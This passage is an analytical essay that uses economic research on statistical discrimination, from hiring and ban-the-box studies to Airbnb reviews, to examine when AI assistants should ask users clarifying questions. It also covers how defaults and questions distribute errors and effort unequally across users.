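According to premise 4, the autism label should matter less once a user adds "I love parties" to a request, because the model then has information about that particular person. Economists have tested the same prediction on employers, landlords and people who rent out their homes. In Phelps's formula the group mean has a weight of 1 − λ, so the group's influence should fall to zero as the evidence about the person becomes perfectly reliable.

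In a real market, the evidence has to meet four conditions before this can happen:

1. It is relevant to the trait in question. A clean criminal record doesn't show whether an applicant can type.
2. It is equally reliable for every group. If λ is 0.8 for one group and 0.5 for another, the group mean keeps a weight of 0.2 in one case and 0.5 in the other.
3. The decision-maker looks at it.
4. The decision-maker believes it.

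Phelps's employer always reads the score and knows exactly how noisy it is, so the formula takes the last two conditions for granted.

### Which gap should shrink

Better information shrinks the pay gap between equally skilled members of two groups, but it doesn't change the gap between the groups' average pay. In the earlier example, where the groups have average skills of 100 and 90, the employer pays them 100 and 90 on average whatever the value of λ, so a researcher who compared average pay would see no change as the employer learned more.

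Asking also makes the two groups' dinner menus less alike. Under the majority default, nobody gets a meatless menu. A model that asks everyone and gets reliable answers gives one to 60% of group B and 10% of group A, so everyone gets the right dinner.

To study how employers learn about workers' skill, a researcher needs a measure of skill that employers lacked when they first set pay. Altonji and Pierret (2001), in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, used a long-running American survey of young people that recorded pay, schooling, and scores on a military aptitude test that employers could not see. Their sample was 2,976 Black and white men. If employers judge new workers by their schooling and learn about their ability on the job, pay should depend less on schooling and more on the test score over time.

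They found that an extra year of schooling went with about 8.3% higher pay when the men started work, and about 6% after ten years. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the aptitude test made almost no difference to starting pay but went with about 7% higher pay after ten years. If abler workers get more training, that could explain why the test score came to matter more, but not easily why schooling came to matter less. So this is fairly good evidence that employers had used schooling as a substitute for missing information. The link between schooling and pay need not disappear, since schooling may itself make people more productive.

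Race followed a different pattern. Among men with the same schooling, test score and type of first job, the estimated pay gap between Black and white workers grew from close to zero to about 12% over ten years. If employers had used race as a guide to skill from the beginning, the gap should not have grown this way. Altonji and Pierret therefore reported little evidence of statistical discrimination by race in wages.

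The growing gap could come from employers who learn about workers but ignore race. When the employer in the earlier example could not see which group applicants belonged to, average pay was 98 in one group and 92 in the other. With no test, that employer would pay everyone 95, and with a perfect test, average pay would be 100 and 90. The gap in average pay grows from 0 to 6 to 10 as the information improves.

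Altonji and Pierret warn that the gap could also widen because Black workers get less training or fewer mentors, or because prejudice matters more in senior jobs. Their estimate of the starting gap is also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 12% in either direction, and they did not study who gets hired. In a working paper with the same title, Altonji and Pierret (1997) described the results as "inconsistent with the hypothesis that firms fully utilize the information in race". That wording is safer because it allows for employers who make some use of race.

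### Taking information away

If information about a person reduces how much their group affects decisions about them, removing that information should increase the group's effect. Many American states and cities have "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal convictions on application forms. Supporters hoped these laws would help Black men, who are more likely to have a conviction. Employers can still check records later, but by then they have already decided whom to interview.

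For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect there in 2015. They varied whether the name was distinctively Black or white and whether the applicant had a felony conviction. Employers who asked about convictions were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without a conviction than one with a conviction, so the answer clearly affected their decisions.

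At companies that had to remove the question about convictions, white applicants' advantage in callbacks rose from 7% to 43%. An earlier version of the paper, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), reported a rise to 45%. The researchers could not choose which companies asked about convictions, but they could compare these companies with the many that had never asked, whose forms the law did not change. Subtracting the change in white applicants' advantage at those companies removes the effect of anything else that happened in the job market at the time.

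This is strong evidence that missing information contributed to the discrimination, because an employer motivated only by dislike of Black applicants has no reason to dislike them more once a question is removed from the form. The 7% advantage that existed when employers could see convictions must have another cause, which could be dislike or a belief about some trait other than criminal history.

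Agan and Starr think the best explanation for the increase is that employers exaggerate how much conviction rates differ by race. A rough calculation supports this. The 2016 version cites an estimate that 25% of Black Americans and 6% of other Americans have a felony conviction. Suppose that employers who can't see records judge each applicant by their estimate of the conviction rate for the applicant's race, and that callbacks fall in proportion to that estimate. If the estimates were accurate, the white advantage would have risen from 7% to about 16%. For it to reach 43%, employers would have to believe that about 70% of Black applicants had a conviction.

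The calculation has two weaknesses. The true rates may be different for young men who apply for entry-level jobs. Callbacks also may not fall in proportion to risk. An employer who interviews only a few people can turn a small difference in predicted quality into a large difference in callbacks, as in Aigner and Cain's example of a hiring cut-off. Employers with accurate beliefs could then produce a gap larger than 16%.

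Hiding convictions can also help some Black applicants while harming others. Agan and Starr describe Keith Finlay's study of states that put criminal records online. Black people without a record had better employment outcomes where records were online, but the overall effect on young Black men appeared negative, perhaps because those with a record lost more than the others gained. In Phelps's model, too, better information lowers the pay of people whose skill is below their group's average.

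### Reviews on Airbnb

Airbnb guests and hosts review each other after a stay. Both start with no reviews, so researchers can study whether discrimination changes as information about them builds up.

In *Can Information Reduce Ethnic Discrimination?*, Laouénan and Rathelot (2022) compared the prices of hosts from ethnic minorities with those of other hosts. Their data cover about 400,000 listings in 19 cities in Europe and North America over a year, as described in an earlier version, *Ethnic Discrimination on an Online Marketplace of Vacation Rentals* (2017). The minority hosts had Arabic or Muslim first names or, in North America, profile pictures showing they were African American. They charged 16% less than other hosts in the same city. Most of that difference reflected location and other visible features of the homes, but a 3.2% gap remained between comparable listings in the same neighbourhood.

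As in the comparison of Phelps with Becker, a gap should shrink as reviews accumulate only if it comes from missing information. This gap shrank, and it was no longer statistically significant among listings with more than 20 reviews. Laouénan and Rathelot estimate that it would disappear if guests knew everything about each home.

They also tested whether guests' expectations were accurate, and found that guests had probably expected too little of minority hosts, whose prices rose faster on average than other hosts' as reviews came in. If expectations had been accurate, pleasant surprises and disappointments would have cancelled out on average. Reviews would still have raised the prices of good homes and lowered those of bad ones, but the average minority host would have gained no more from them than other hosts did.

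Laouénan and Rathelot attribute 2.5 of the 3.2 points to such mistakes. In the 2017 version, they attributed 2.5 points to all statistical discrimination, and only about half of that to mistaken beliefs. The evidence that guests underestimated minority hosts is therefore stronger than the estimate of how large an effect this had.

The shrinking gap is good evidence that missing information contributed to it, because the study followed the same listings over time. But it doesn't rule out dislike altogether. A home with many good reviews may attract so many requests that the host can fill it with guests who don't mind the host's ethnicity. The price gap could then close even if other guests remained just as prejudiced.

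Reviews also affect how hosts treat guests. In *Reducing Discrimination with Reviews in the Sharing Economy*, Ruomeng Cui, Jun Li and Dennis Zhang sent requests from fictitious guests to 1,801 hosts in four experiments. In a summary of the main results, *Reducing Discrimination in the Sharing Economy with Reviews* (2019), they report that hosts accepted 47.9% of guests with white-sounding names and 28.8% of guests with African American-sounding names when the guests had no reviews. When guests had one positive review, hosts accepted 56.2% and 58.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

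The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Reducing Discrimination with More Information* (2019), took this to mean that dislike is weak and statistical discrimination common. But another of the experiments casts doubt on that conclusion, because a blank review also significantly reduced the gap. A blank review showed only that another host had let the guest stay, not how tidy or friendly the guest was.

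Even that may be useful information, since a guest whom nobody has ever hosted is a bigger risk. Cui and colleagues also mention that hosts may follow each other's example. A host who sees that someone else accepted a Black guest may feel that accepting is normal, without changing any belief about the guest. A review would then close the gap by changing what hosts consider acceptable, and Phelps's theory would not explain the change.

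Another problem is that hosts make a yes-or-no decision, so a good review can close the gap in acceptances without changing a host's dislike of Black guests. Suppose a host accepts anyone with a rating of at least 100 but takes 5 points off for Black guests out of dislike. A white guest and a Black guest who would both deserve 102 get 102 and 97, so the host accepts only the white guest. If a good review adds 10 points to each rating, they get 112 and 107, and the host accepts both.

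The review raised acceptance by 29 percentage points for Black guests but only 8 for white guests. This is some evidence against this explanation, since a review worth the same to both groups might be expected to raise their rates by similar amounts. But if, for example, about 40% of the homes were unavailable to anyone on the requested dates, the acceptance rate for white guests was already close to the maximum.

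Individual information also has to be believable to reduce discrimination. In one experiment, some guests wrote in their request that they were neat and friendly. Among these guests, hosts still accepted those with white-sounding names 12.8 percentage points more often, a gap statistically similar to the one among guests who made no such claim. Anyone can claim to be tidy, so the claim has a λ close to 0. A user who answers a model's question also describes themselves, but has little reason to lie about what they want for dinner.

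Laouénan and Rathelot cite an objection by the economist James Heckman to experiments that add facts to some applications and leave them out of others. People usually mention facts in their favour, so an employer may draw a conclusion from a missing one. A guest with no reviews may likewise look suspicious. If so, comparing guests with and without reviews would not show the effect of information alone. The ban-the-box laws largely avoid this problem because they removed the question for everyone who applied to a company, so employers could infer nothing from an applicant's silence.

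### Information that nobody reads

An employer with a pile of applications may not read them all. In *Attention Discrimination* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2014), a decision-maker first sees an applicant's group and then chooses how much effort to put into learning more. That effort determines λ, so the decision-maker is also choosing how much weight to give the group.

Reading an application is worth the effort only if it might change the decision. Suppose two groups have average scores of 100 and 95, both with a variance of 100, and that reading gives evidence with a λ of 0.8 for either group. An employer hires only people with a predicted quality of at least 110, and a landlord accepts anyone with at least 90. Each gains 1 for every point an accepted applicant is above the threshold and loses 1 for every point below it. The table shows the average value of reading an application to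 each of them.

| | Applicant from the group with a mean of 100 | Applicant from the group with a mean of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer who requires 110 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Landlord who requires 90 | 0.59 | 1.61 |

If reading costs 0.4, the employer reads applications only from the group with the higher mean. Anyone from the other group will probably fall short, so the employer rejects them all unread. The landlord would accept most people from either group and reads to find the exceptions, who are more common in the group with the lower mean. If reading costs 1, the landlord reads only about applicants from that group.

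Bartoš and colleagues tested this with applications that linked to a résumé, so they could see which employers opened it. In the Czech Republic, they answered 274 job advertisements. Employers opened the résumés of 63% of applicants with names typical of the majority, but only 47.5% of those with Asian names. Contrary to the prediction, employers opened 66% of the résumés with Roma names, although they invited Roma applicants to interviews less often than majority applicants.

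In Germany the link led to an error message, so an employer who wanted the résumé had to write back. Employers wrote back to 31% of applicants with typical German names and 19% of those with Turkish names. They also wrote back less often to applicants who said they had been looking for work for 18 months, so ethnicity isn't the only thing that discourages employers.

Czech landlords did the opposite, as the model predicts. They opened the personal web pages of 41% of applicants with Asian or Roma names and 33% of majority applicants. When landlords had only a name, they invited 78% of majority applicants and 41% of minority applicants to see the flat. When the email linked to a web page, the figures were 72% and 49%, so the gap fell from 37 percentage points to 23. Among landlords who opened the page, it was 18 points.

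The remaining gap doesn't prove that landlords disliked minorities. The pages gave the applicant's age, education, occupation, marital status and smoking habits, but a landlord might also want to know whether the applicant had paid the rent on their last flat. Landlords who opened a page may also have differed from those who didn't. The clicks don't show that the landlords' motive was purely statistical either, because an applicant's "quality" in the model can include how much the decision-maker likes the applicant's ethnic group. An employer who dislikes a group therefore also has less reason to read its applications.

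These results suggest another explanation for experiments in which better information failed to help. Bartoš and colleagues discuss an American study in which a stronger résumé increased callbacks more for applicants with white-sounding names than for those with African American-sounding names. Employers may have given weight to race itself, but the same result would occur if some of them stopped reading at the name. Providing information therefore tests premise 4 only if people take it in.

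### Better information, same racial mix

Information about individual applicants may hardly change the gap in hiring, even when an employer reads and believes it. Autor and Scarborough (2004), in *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, studied an American retail chain whose 1,363 stores added a personality test to hiring between June 1999 and June 2000. Applicants answered 100 questions on a computer, and the firm strongly discouraged managers from hiring anyone who scored in the bottom quarter. On average, Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations below white applicants and Hispanic applicants scored 0.12 below, so the test could have led the stores to hire fewer people from both groups.

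The racial mix of new employees did not measurably change. Employees hired with the test stayed in the job 10% to 12% longer, which the researchers treat as a sign of better hiring because unreliable workers tend to quit or get fired. Black and white employees both stayed about 23 days longer. The estimate for Hispanic employees was 13 days, but the difference could be due to chance.

Autor and Scarborough explain this with a model close to Phelps's. Managers had already formed an impression of applicants in interviews. If that impression was right on average, they learned nothing new about the groups from the test, which only helped them tell individuals apart. For example, suppose two groups of equal size have average skills of 100 and 95, with a variance of 100 in each, and the firm hires the most promising 10% of all applicants.

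| What the firm uses | Share hired from the group with a mean of 100 | Share hired from the group with a mean of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| An interview with a λ of 0.5 | 15.7% | 4.3% |
| The interview and an equally good test | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| Perfect information | 14.2% | 5.8% |

The test reduces the weight on the group mean from 0.5 to 0.33, consistent with premise 4, but the gap in hiring rates falls only from 11.4 percentage points to 10. Even perfect information leaves a gap of 8.4 points, because the groups actually differ in this example. The biggest change is in which members of each group get the job. A gap that remains after information improves therefore does not prove prejudice.

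The racial mix would also have changed little if the stores' interviews and the test had been equally biased against minorities, so the unchanged mix doesn't prove that the interviews were fair. Autor and Scarborough used simulations to compare the possibilities and concluded that the interviews and the test were probably both unbiased. They also assumed that the test was equally reliable for all groups, citing research in which employment tests predicted job performance about equally well for minority and majority workers. Aigner and Cain had instead made unequal reliability their main case, based on evidence about the SAT and college grades.

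In the same model, an accurate test lowers minority hiring if managers had previously been too generous to minority applicants in interviews. The effect of new information on a group depends on which way the earlier judgement was wrong. Similarly, an AI model that overestimates how many people like folk music, as OpenAI's did, would choose fewer folk songs overall if it asked users what they like. People who love folk would then get a playlist that suited them only if they told it they do.

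## When a question is worth asking, and for whom

Phelps's employer reads a test score that already exists, but a chat user has to take the time to read and answer a question to tell the model that they love folk music. Most users get nothing from answering because they wanted the default anyway. Asking everyone therefore takes a little of each user's time for the sake of a few who benefit a lot. Park and colleagues built their model to work out when this is worthwhile.

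### Two clusters of travellers

The model has two clusters of users with opposite tastes. For example, wherever an itinerary leaves a choice, users in one cluster typically want a museum and users in the other want a restaurant. The itinerary has n of these choices, called features. On each feature, a user's preference differs from the cluster's with probability p, which is below one half, so a museum lover may still want one famous restaurant. The system is given the size of each cluster and the value of p, but not the user's cluster. It asks about k features, gets those right, and guesses the rest.

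utility = n − k − B

Here B is the number of wrong guesses. A user starts with n points and loses one for each question and one for each wrong guess.

Park and colleagues let the system ask only about single features, such as a particular museum or restaurant. They rule out asking for the cluster directly because it may have no obvious name, or because users may not want to reveal it if, for example, it reflects how much money they have.

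The simplest case has no flips, so one answer reveals all of a user's tastes. The table assumes that 10% of users are in the minority cluster.

| | Majority user | Minority user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 features, no question | 6 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6 features, one question | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 features, no question | 30 | 0 | 27 |
| 30 features, one question | 29 | 29 | 29 |

A system that maximises average utility asks about the long itinerary but not the short one. If it doesn't ask, it makes n mistakes for each minority user, one per feature. This averages πn mistakes per user, where π is the minority's share of users. The system should therefore ask when πn mistakes are worse for a user than being asked. If being asked is as bad as one mistake, a question about six features is justified only when the minority is larger than 17% of users, while a question about 30 features is justified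 for any minority above 3.3%.

This is a special case of the general rule in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), where the value of a question is the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best it can expect now. The paper's example is a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, a question about the table is probably worth more than one about the food. Park and colleagues count every feature equally, so their n is best read as the number of features the user cares about.

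### When one answer reveals less

When tastes can flip, a user who picks a restaurant may be a restaurant lover or a museum lover with one atypical taste. If 10% of users are restaurant lovers, the user is more likely to be a museum lover whenever the flip probability p is above 10%. A single answer then changes none of the other guesses. The same accuracy threshold applies to Haupt's hints. Two answers in favour of restaurants may still be enough to change the other guesses. The table gives average utility for 30 features and a 10% minority.

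| Chance that a feature flips (p) | No question | One question | Two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.00 | 29.00 | 28.00 |
| 0.05 | 25.80 | 26.25 | 26.30 |
| 0.10 | 24.60 | 23.78 | 24.57 |
| 0.20 | 22.20 | 21.46 | 21.19 |

In the third row, the system does best on average by asking nothing, but only by 0.03 points. Asking two questions would raise a minority user's expected utility by about 18 points, from 3 to 20.9, and lower a majority user's by 2, from 27 to 25. Asking nothing still gives the higher average because there are nine majority users for every minority user.

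Park and colleagues find that with a 90/10 split and three or six features, asking never raises the average, whatever p is. When the clusters are equal in size, asking is worthwhile for any task with more than two features if p is low enough.

### Giving more weight to the worst-served users

A planner who minds inequality can replace the average of users' utilities with the average of

utility^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

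where η is the planner's inequality aversion. At η = 0 this is the ordinary average. As η approaches 1, it ranks outcomes by the product of everyone's utilities, and as η grows without limit, only the worst-off users count.

A little inequality aversion changes the decision about the six-feature itinerary. At η = 0.5, the planner compares average square roots. Not asking gives 0.9 × √6, or 2.20, and asking gives √5, or 2.24, so the planner asks. The planner switches to asking once η rises above about 0.42.

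Inequality aversion also changes how the system guesses. A system that maximises the average fills every gap to suit the user's most likely cluster. An inequality-averse one may hedge by mixing museums and restaurants. If it couldn't ask about the six features, it could choose three of each and give everyone 3 points. The minority would get more than the 0 they would otherwise get, but everyone would get 5 if the system asked. Tossing a coin to choose either all museums or all restaurants doesn't help in this model, because the planner judges the plan each user ends up with, and half the users would still get the wrong one.

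A planner who hedges makes fuller use of the answers. With ten features, equal clusters and four questions, a planner who cares only about the average fills the remaining six features with restaurants, both for someone who picks four restaurants and for someone who picks three restaurants and a museum. A planner with extreme inequality aversion gives the first person five restaurants and a museum, and the second person four restaurants and two museums.

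The best number of questions rises and then falls as the planner becomes more inequality-averse. With 25 features, equal clusters and p = 0.1, Park and colleagues find that the best number is four at η = 2, six at η = 5 and two at η = 10.

A smaller example shows why it falls. With three features, equal clusters and a p of 0.1, one question gives the highest average. But at very high η, the planner cares almost entirely about the share of users who end up with 0 points. If the system asks nothing and hedges, that share is 4.5%, the users for whom all three guesses are wrong. It rises to 9% with one question and 18% with two, since fewer guesses remain that could turn out right. With three questions, everyone ends up with 0 points, because they get a perfect itinerary but spend all 3 points on answering.

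So the fall depends on the penalty for each question. With a penalty of 1, a user who gets a perfect plan after answering three questions scores no higher than one whose plan is wrong in every respect. Few real users would rate the two outcomes that way. If the penalty were smaller than the value of a feature, asking about everything would give every user a positive score.

The variety of outputs also rises and then falls as concern for the worst-off grows. Park and colleagues measure variety by entropy, which is 0 if every user gets the same output and 1 if two outputs are equally common. In the example with 25 features, entropy rises from 1.23 with four questions to 2.42 with six, then falls to 1.50 with two. The system can vary its output only as much as the answers vary, and two yes-or-no questions separate users into three groups by the number of times they said yes.

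### A test with sushi

Park and colleagues tested the model on real preferences, using a dataset in which 5,000 people had each ranked ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked. A simulated system asked about one kind at a time, in an order chosen to reveal as much as possible, and filled in the rest with the most likely values given the answers. Each question reduced utility by 0.3, so utility was 10 − 0.3k − B.

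Asking beat not asking only with three or more questions, and four questions gave the highest average. The best number was nine when inequality aversion was η = 5, and ten, which means asking about everything, when it was η = 10. The number did not fall again at high inequality aversion, because ten questions at 0.3 points each still leave every user with 7 points.

The test supports the point that more concern for the worst-served users can justify more questions. The result at η = 10 is less convincing. Everyone in the data likes exactly two of the ten kinds, so a system that asked nothing and guessed "not liked" ten times would make two mistakes for each person and give everyone 8 points. No planner, however averse to inequality, should prefer 7 points for everyone. The finding must therefore depend on how the simulation fills the gaps, which isn't designed for an inequality-averse planner.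 Ten guesses of "not liked" would also be useless to someone ordering dinner, so counting mistakes is a poor measure of what these users want.

### Who gets asked

Park and colleagues assume that the system's prior matches the population. Suppose instead that the system estimates the minority at 2% of users when the true share is 10%. For a 30-feature itinerary with no flips, it values a question at 0.02 × 30, or 0.6. Asking subtracts 1 from utility, so the system doesn't ask, and average utility is 27 instead of the 29 it would reach by asking. In the earlier examples of a wrong prior, a clear answer usually corrected the plan, but here the wrong prior keeps the system from asking, so there is no answer to correct it. Similarly, some employers in Escudé and colleagues' model refuse to interview a group.

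The model also assumes that answering is equally burdensome for everyone, although its creators acknowledge that the burden varies. Suppose a question imposes a burden of 1 on a majority user and 3 on a minority user, perhaps because the minority user is writing in a second language. With a 10% minority, the average burden is 1.2. An itinerary with 11 features would justify a question if the burden were 1 for everyone, since 0.1 × 11 = 1.1, but it does not when the average is 1.2. A system that maximises the average net benefit is then less likely to ask, because the users who would benefit most from the question find it harder to answer.

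How much of a burden a question is also depends on what else the person has to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent that needs one person's attention for several tasks, so when the agent looks up a missing fact itself, the person has more time for other questions. This works better for facts than for tastes, which the agent often can't look up.

A third assumption is that the output always follows the user's answers. If it followed them only 30% of the time, the value of asking about the 30-feature itinerary would fall from 3 to 0.9, and the question would no longer be worth asking.

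Park and colleagues' system asks everyone or nobody, because all users look alike at the start. A system that had a cue to each user's group might ask only some of them. In the earlier menu example, 60% of the 20 users in group B and 10% of the 80 in group A want a meatless menu. Suppose that the bother of answering a question offsets 15% of the value of getting the right menu. If the system can't tell which group a user is in, it should ask everyone, because its best guess would be wrong for 20% of them. If it can tell, it should ask everyone in B, where its best guess would be wrong for 40%, and nobody in A, where it would be wrong for 10%.

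Average utility rises from 0.85 to 0.89, but the eight people in A who want a meatless menu now get meat. Everyone in B gets the right menu, but only people in B have to answer a question, including the eight who eat meat. They may dislike being asked about their diet because of their names. Phelps's formula doesn't capture this kind of unequal treatment, in which better information removes the errors about a group but the group has to provide it.

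### Users who write more without being asked

Users can also say more in the first place. In the mathematical model by Castro and colleagues, they choose how precisely to describe what they want. The AI combines the description with the population average exactly as Phelps's employer combines a score with a group mean. The description has a reliability λ, and the expected squared error is the one worked out earlier for the pace of an itinerary. But here the user chooses λ and pays for it:

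total loss = expected squared error + e × effort

effort = −½ × ln(1 − λ)

The weight on effort, e (λ in Castro and colleagues' notation), reflects things like how hard it is to put the preference into words. Saying nothing takes no effort. A description with a reliability of 0.5 takes 0.35 units of effort, one with a reliability of 0.8 takes 0.80, and a perfect one would take an infinite amount. A user can also do the task without the AI and get exactly what they want, but with a fixed penalty.

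In the itinerary example, suppose the average preferred pace is 50 with a variance of 100, e is 100, and the loss from planning the trip alone is 110. Each user picks the option with the smallest total loss.

| Pace the user wants | Best choice | Reliability of the description | Expected squared error | Cost of effort | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Accept the default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
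| 55 | Accept the default | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 58 | Accept the default | 0 | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| 60 | Describe the preference | 0.50 | 50 | 35 | 85 |
| 65 | Describe the preference | 0.71 | 39 | 62 | 101 |
| 70 | Plan the trip alone | none sent | 0 | 110 | 110 |

About 61% of users are within 8.7 points of the average and accept the default. About a third write a description, and about 6% leave. The largest errors affect users near the edges of that range, who want a pace of about 41 or 59. Their expected squared error is 75, because their tastes differ noticeably from the default but not enough to make writing a description worthwhile.

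According to Premise 3, the errors fall on people with unusual preferences. In this model, the user at 65 gets a better itinerary than the user at 58, despite having more unusual tastes. But the user at 65 is worse off overall, because total loss rises with distance from the average until it reaches its maximum of 110. A developer who compared only the finished itineraries would conclude that the AI serves the user at 65 better and would miss the work that user put in.

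These results depend on users knowing what the AI will do by default and how much a fuller description would improve it. Someone using an AI for the first time knows neither. The AI in the model also doesn't treat a long description as a sign of unusual taste, although a real AI might. The number of people who leave depends heavily on how hard the task is without help. If the difficulty of planning the trip alone were 140 instead of 110, almost nobody would leave.

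### A gap in quality or a gap in effort

When the AI asks for details or users volunteer them, the gap in answer quality can close, but some users then have to put in more effort than others. Users with common tastes get what they want from a short request, while the others have to explain themselves first. The autistic users who felt they had to disclose their autism to get suitable advice complained about this.

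The size of the gap depends on who has to act. A direct question takes the same effort from everyone, at least in Park and colleagues' model. If the system guesses first and waits for corrections, only the people it guessed wrong about have to act. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes this option in its calculation and notes that acting directly may be best if the user can easily correct the assistant afterwards. OpenAI's Rochester example works this way, since a user who meant another Rochester can say so.

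In the example with six features and a 10% minority, suppose that correcting a wrong itinerary costs 2 points.

| | Majority user | Minority user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, and nobody corrects it | 6 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Ask everyone | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Guess, and every minority user corrects it | 6 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Guess, and half the minority users correct it | 6 | 2 on average | 5.6 |

Guessing first gives better results on average than asking, even if half the people who get the wrong itinerary never say so. But for the minority it is worse than asking, and much worse if many of them put up with the mistake.

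People often accept AI drafts that don't match how they write. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), 86 Japanese and 89 American workers each wrote three emails to an imaginary boss in their own language. They wrote the first unaided. For the other two they started from AI drafts, one direct and the other indirect and apologetic, which they could edit or ignore. The Japanese participants' unaided emails were more indirect and apologetic than the Americans'. With either draft, the AI's words made up more than 85% of the final email on average.

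The unfamiliar style changed people's writing most. The direct draft shifted Japanese writers' emails by 3.70 markers of indirectness or apology per 100 words, while the indirect draft shifted them by 0.23. For Americans, the indirect draft shifted emails by 4.90 and the direct one by 0.53. If people keep most of any draft, those whose own style is furthest from it will move the most, so these results don't show that people are especially susceptible to a foreign style.

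Castro and colleagues' model predicts that people further from the default put in more effort. The emails support this only weakly. Japanese participants edited the direct draft, the less familiar style, slightly more. AI text made up 87% of their emails with that draft and 90% with the indirect one. For Americans the difference was not statistically significant. The drafts were chosen to contrast strongly in style, and people may edit more carefully when a real boss will read the result. The comparison leaves out people who did not request both drafts, including more than a third of the Americans. Some of those who requested neither said they wanted to write something more genuine. This resembles the choice to work alone in the model, but nobody measured how unusual their tastes were.

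An earlier experiment, *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), looked more directly for a difference in effort. In it, 118 people in India and the United States wrote four short texts, and 65 of them received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The model often suggested pizza as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite festival. Indian writers changed at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of texts, compared with 59.4% for Americans.

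The paper reports this difference as highly significant, but its test treated 100 resampled versions of the data as independent observations. With 144 Indian texts and 116 American ones, a gap of four percentage points could easily be due to chance. Indian writers also gained less speed per accepted suggestion, but they accepted more suggestions, so the total time saved was about the same in both countries. The suggestions did make the Indian writers' texts more like those of Americans. In both experiments, the clearer harm from a poorly fitting default was to what people wrote, and the evidence that they worked harder is weak.

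### Making it cheaper to say what you want

If users had an easier way to express their preferences, both gaps would shrink. If the weight on effort in the itinerary example falls from 100 to 50, the share of users who accept the default falls from 61% to about 54%, and the largest error among them falls from 75 to 56. The total loss of the user at 65 drops from 101 to 65. The user at 70 returns to the AI, and their loss drops from 110 to 69. Nothing changes for the users at 50 and 55, who still accept the default.

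Asking better questions is one way to reduce the burden on users. M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details, and trained a language model to recover them by questioning a simulated user. They then tested the model with 76 people who tried to reproduce reference images. People matched the images more closely, with fewer questions and in less time, than they did with the untrained model. But they were describing a picture they could see, which is probably easier than describing a holiday they have not yet imagined.

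Saving an answer for later can make a question worth asking. A question about the six-feature itinerary has a benefit of 0.6 and a burden of 1, so it isn't worth asking for one trip. If the answer also applies to the next trip, the benefit rises to 1.2, which exceeds the burden. *Vision* (2026) makes a related suggestion for assistants that control things like window blinds. When the assistant's prediction rests mainly on what most people want, it might ask about a general habit, such as whether the user usually wants the blinds closed in the afternoon sun. When it knows the habit but not the situation, it might ask whether the user is working on the screen right now. Users could also limit how often it may ask.

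Developers already influence this trade-off through their instructions. In *LHAW* (2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could question a simulated user during long tasks. When the instructions described an available supervisor, the agent completed more of the work but gained less from each question. The instructions that described a busy executive allowed interruptions only to prevent a factual failure and called for "a reasonable assumption" about minor details. Such an instruction leaves details like an unusual taste to the default.

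Some people can't easily answer a question in words. *Beyond expert users* (2026) describes a study in which people who were asked what kind of neckline they wanted on a sweater could say they weren't sure and ask to see examples. Showing options lets users recognise what they want without having to describe it, but the options have to differ. A walker learns nothing from comparing three near-identical itineraries through Beijing, and picking one doesn't show what they want. M R and colleagues also note that one system, which improves images by having users pick the ones they prefer, struggles when the request leaves out the main object, because there are too many possibilities to show.

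A model can also use one answer to predict others, as Park and colleagues' system does with its two clusters. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns from complete profiles of simulated users which preferences tend to go together. For a new user, it asks about five preferences and predicts the rest. Its final answers matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a language model trained by trial and error to ask questions, and it needed far fewer questions to match that model's performance.

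The prediction still relies on population patterns, but it now starts from something the user has said. In Bose and colleagues' example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. Someone who asks for detail but dislikes worked examples would probably get them anyway, unless the model also asked about examples. The method aims for the best average match across users, so a high score doesn't show how well it serves people with unusual combinations of preferences.

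## Whether users' answers correct the output

Park and colleagues assume that the system gets every feature it asks about right. According to premise 5, something similar is true of real models: asking supplies information about the user, and the model uses it. For this to happen, several steps have to work in turn:

1. The model notices that the request leaves something open, and asks.
2. It asks about a feature that matters to this user.
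3. Any options it offers include what the user wants.
4. The user knows what they want and says so.
5. The model applies the answer.
6. The user catches whatever is still wrong.

Suppose each of the first five steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, and the model falls back on the default when any of them fails. All five then work for about 59% of users. In the China example, about 12 of the 20 walkers get a walking trip, and the other 8 have to catch the mistake themselves. All 80 sightseers get the sights either way. A fault anywhere in the process therefore harms the people whom asking was meant to help, which is easy to miss when the overall success rate is 92%.

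### Noticing the gap

Su and Cardie tested ten models released before mid-2025. When told to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. They also called many clear questions ambiguous, so that figure overstates how well they spot ambiguity. In ordinary use, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions. The models asked less when they were given relevant Wikipedia passages.

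A missing preference is probably harder to notice than an ambiguity. When Wen and colleagues removed the scope of a research query, such as its time period or country, the agents' web searches used more words that appeared in neither the query nor the documents they had read. This could be a warning that the agent is filling a gap from its training. The use of such words did not change significantly when they removed a preference.

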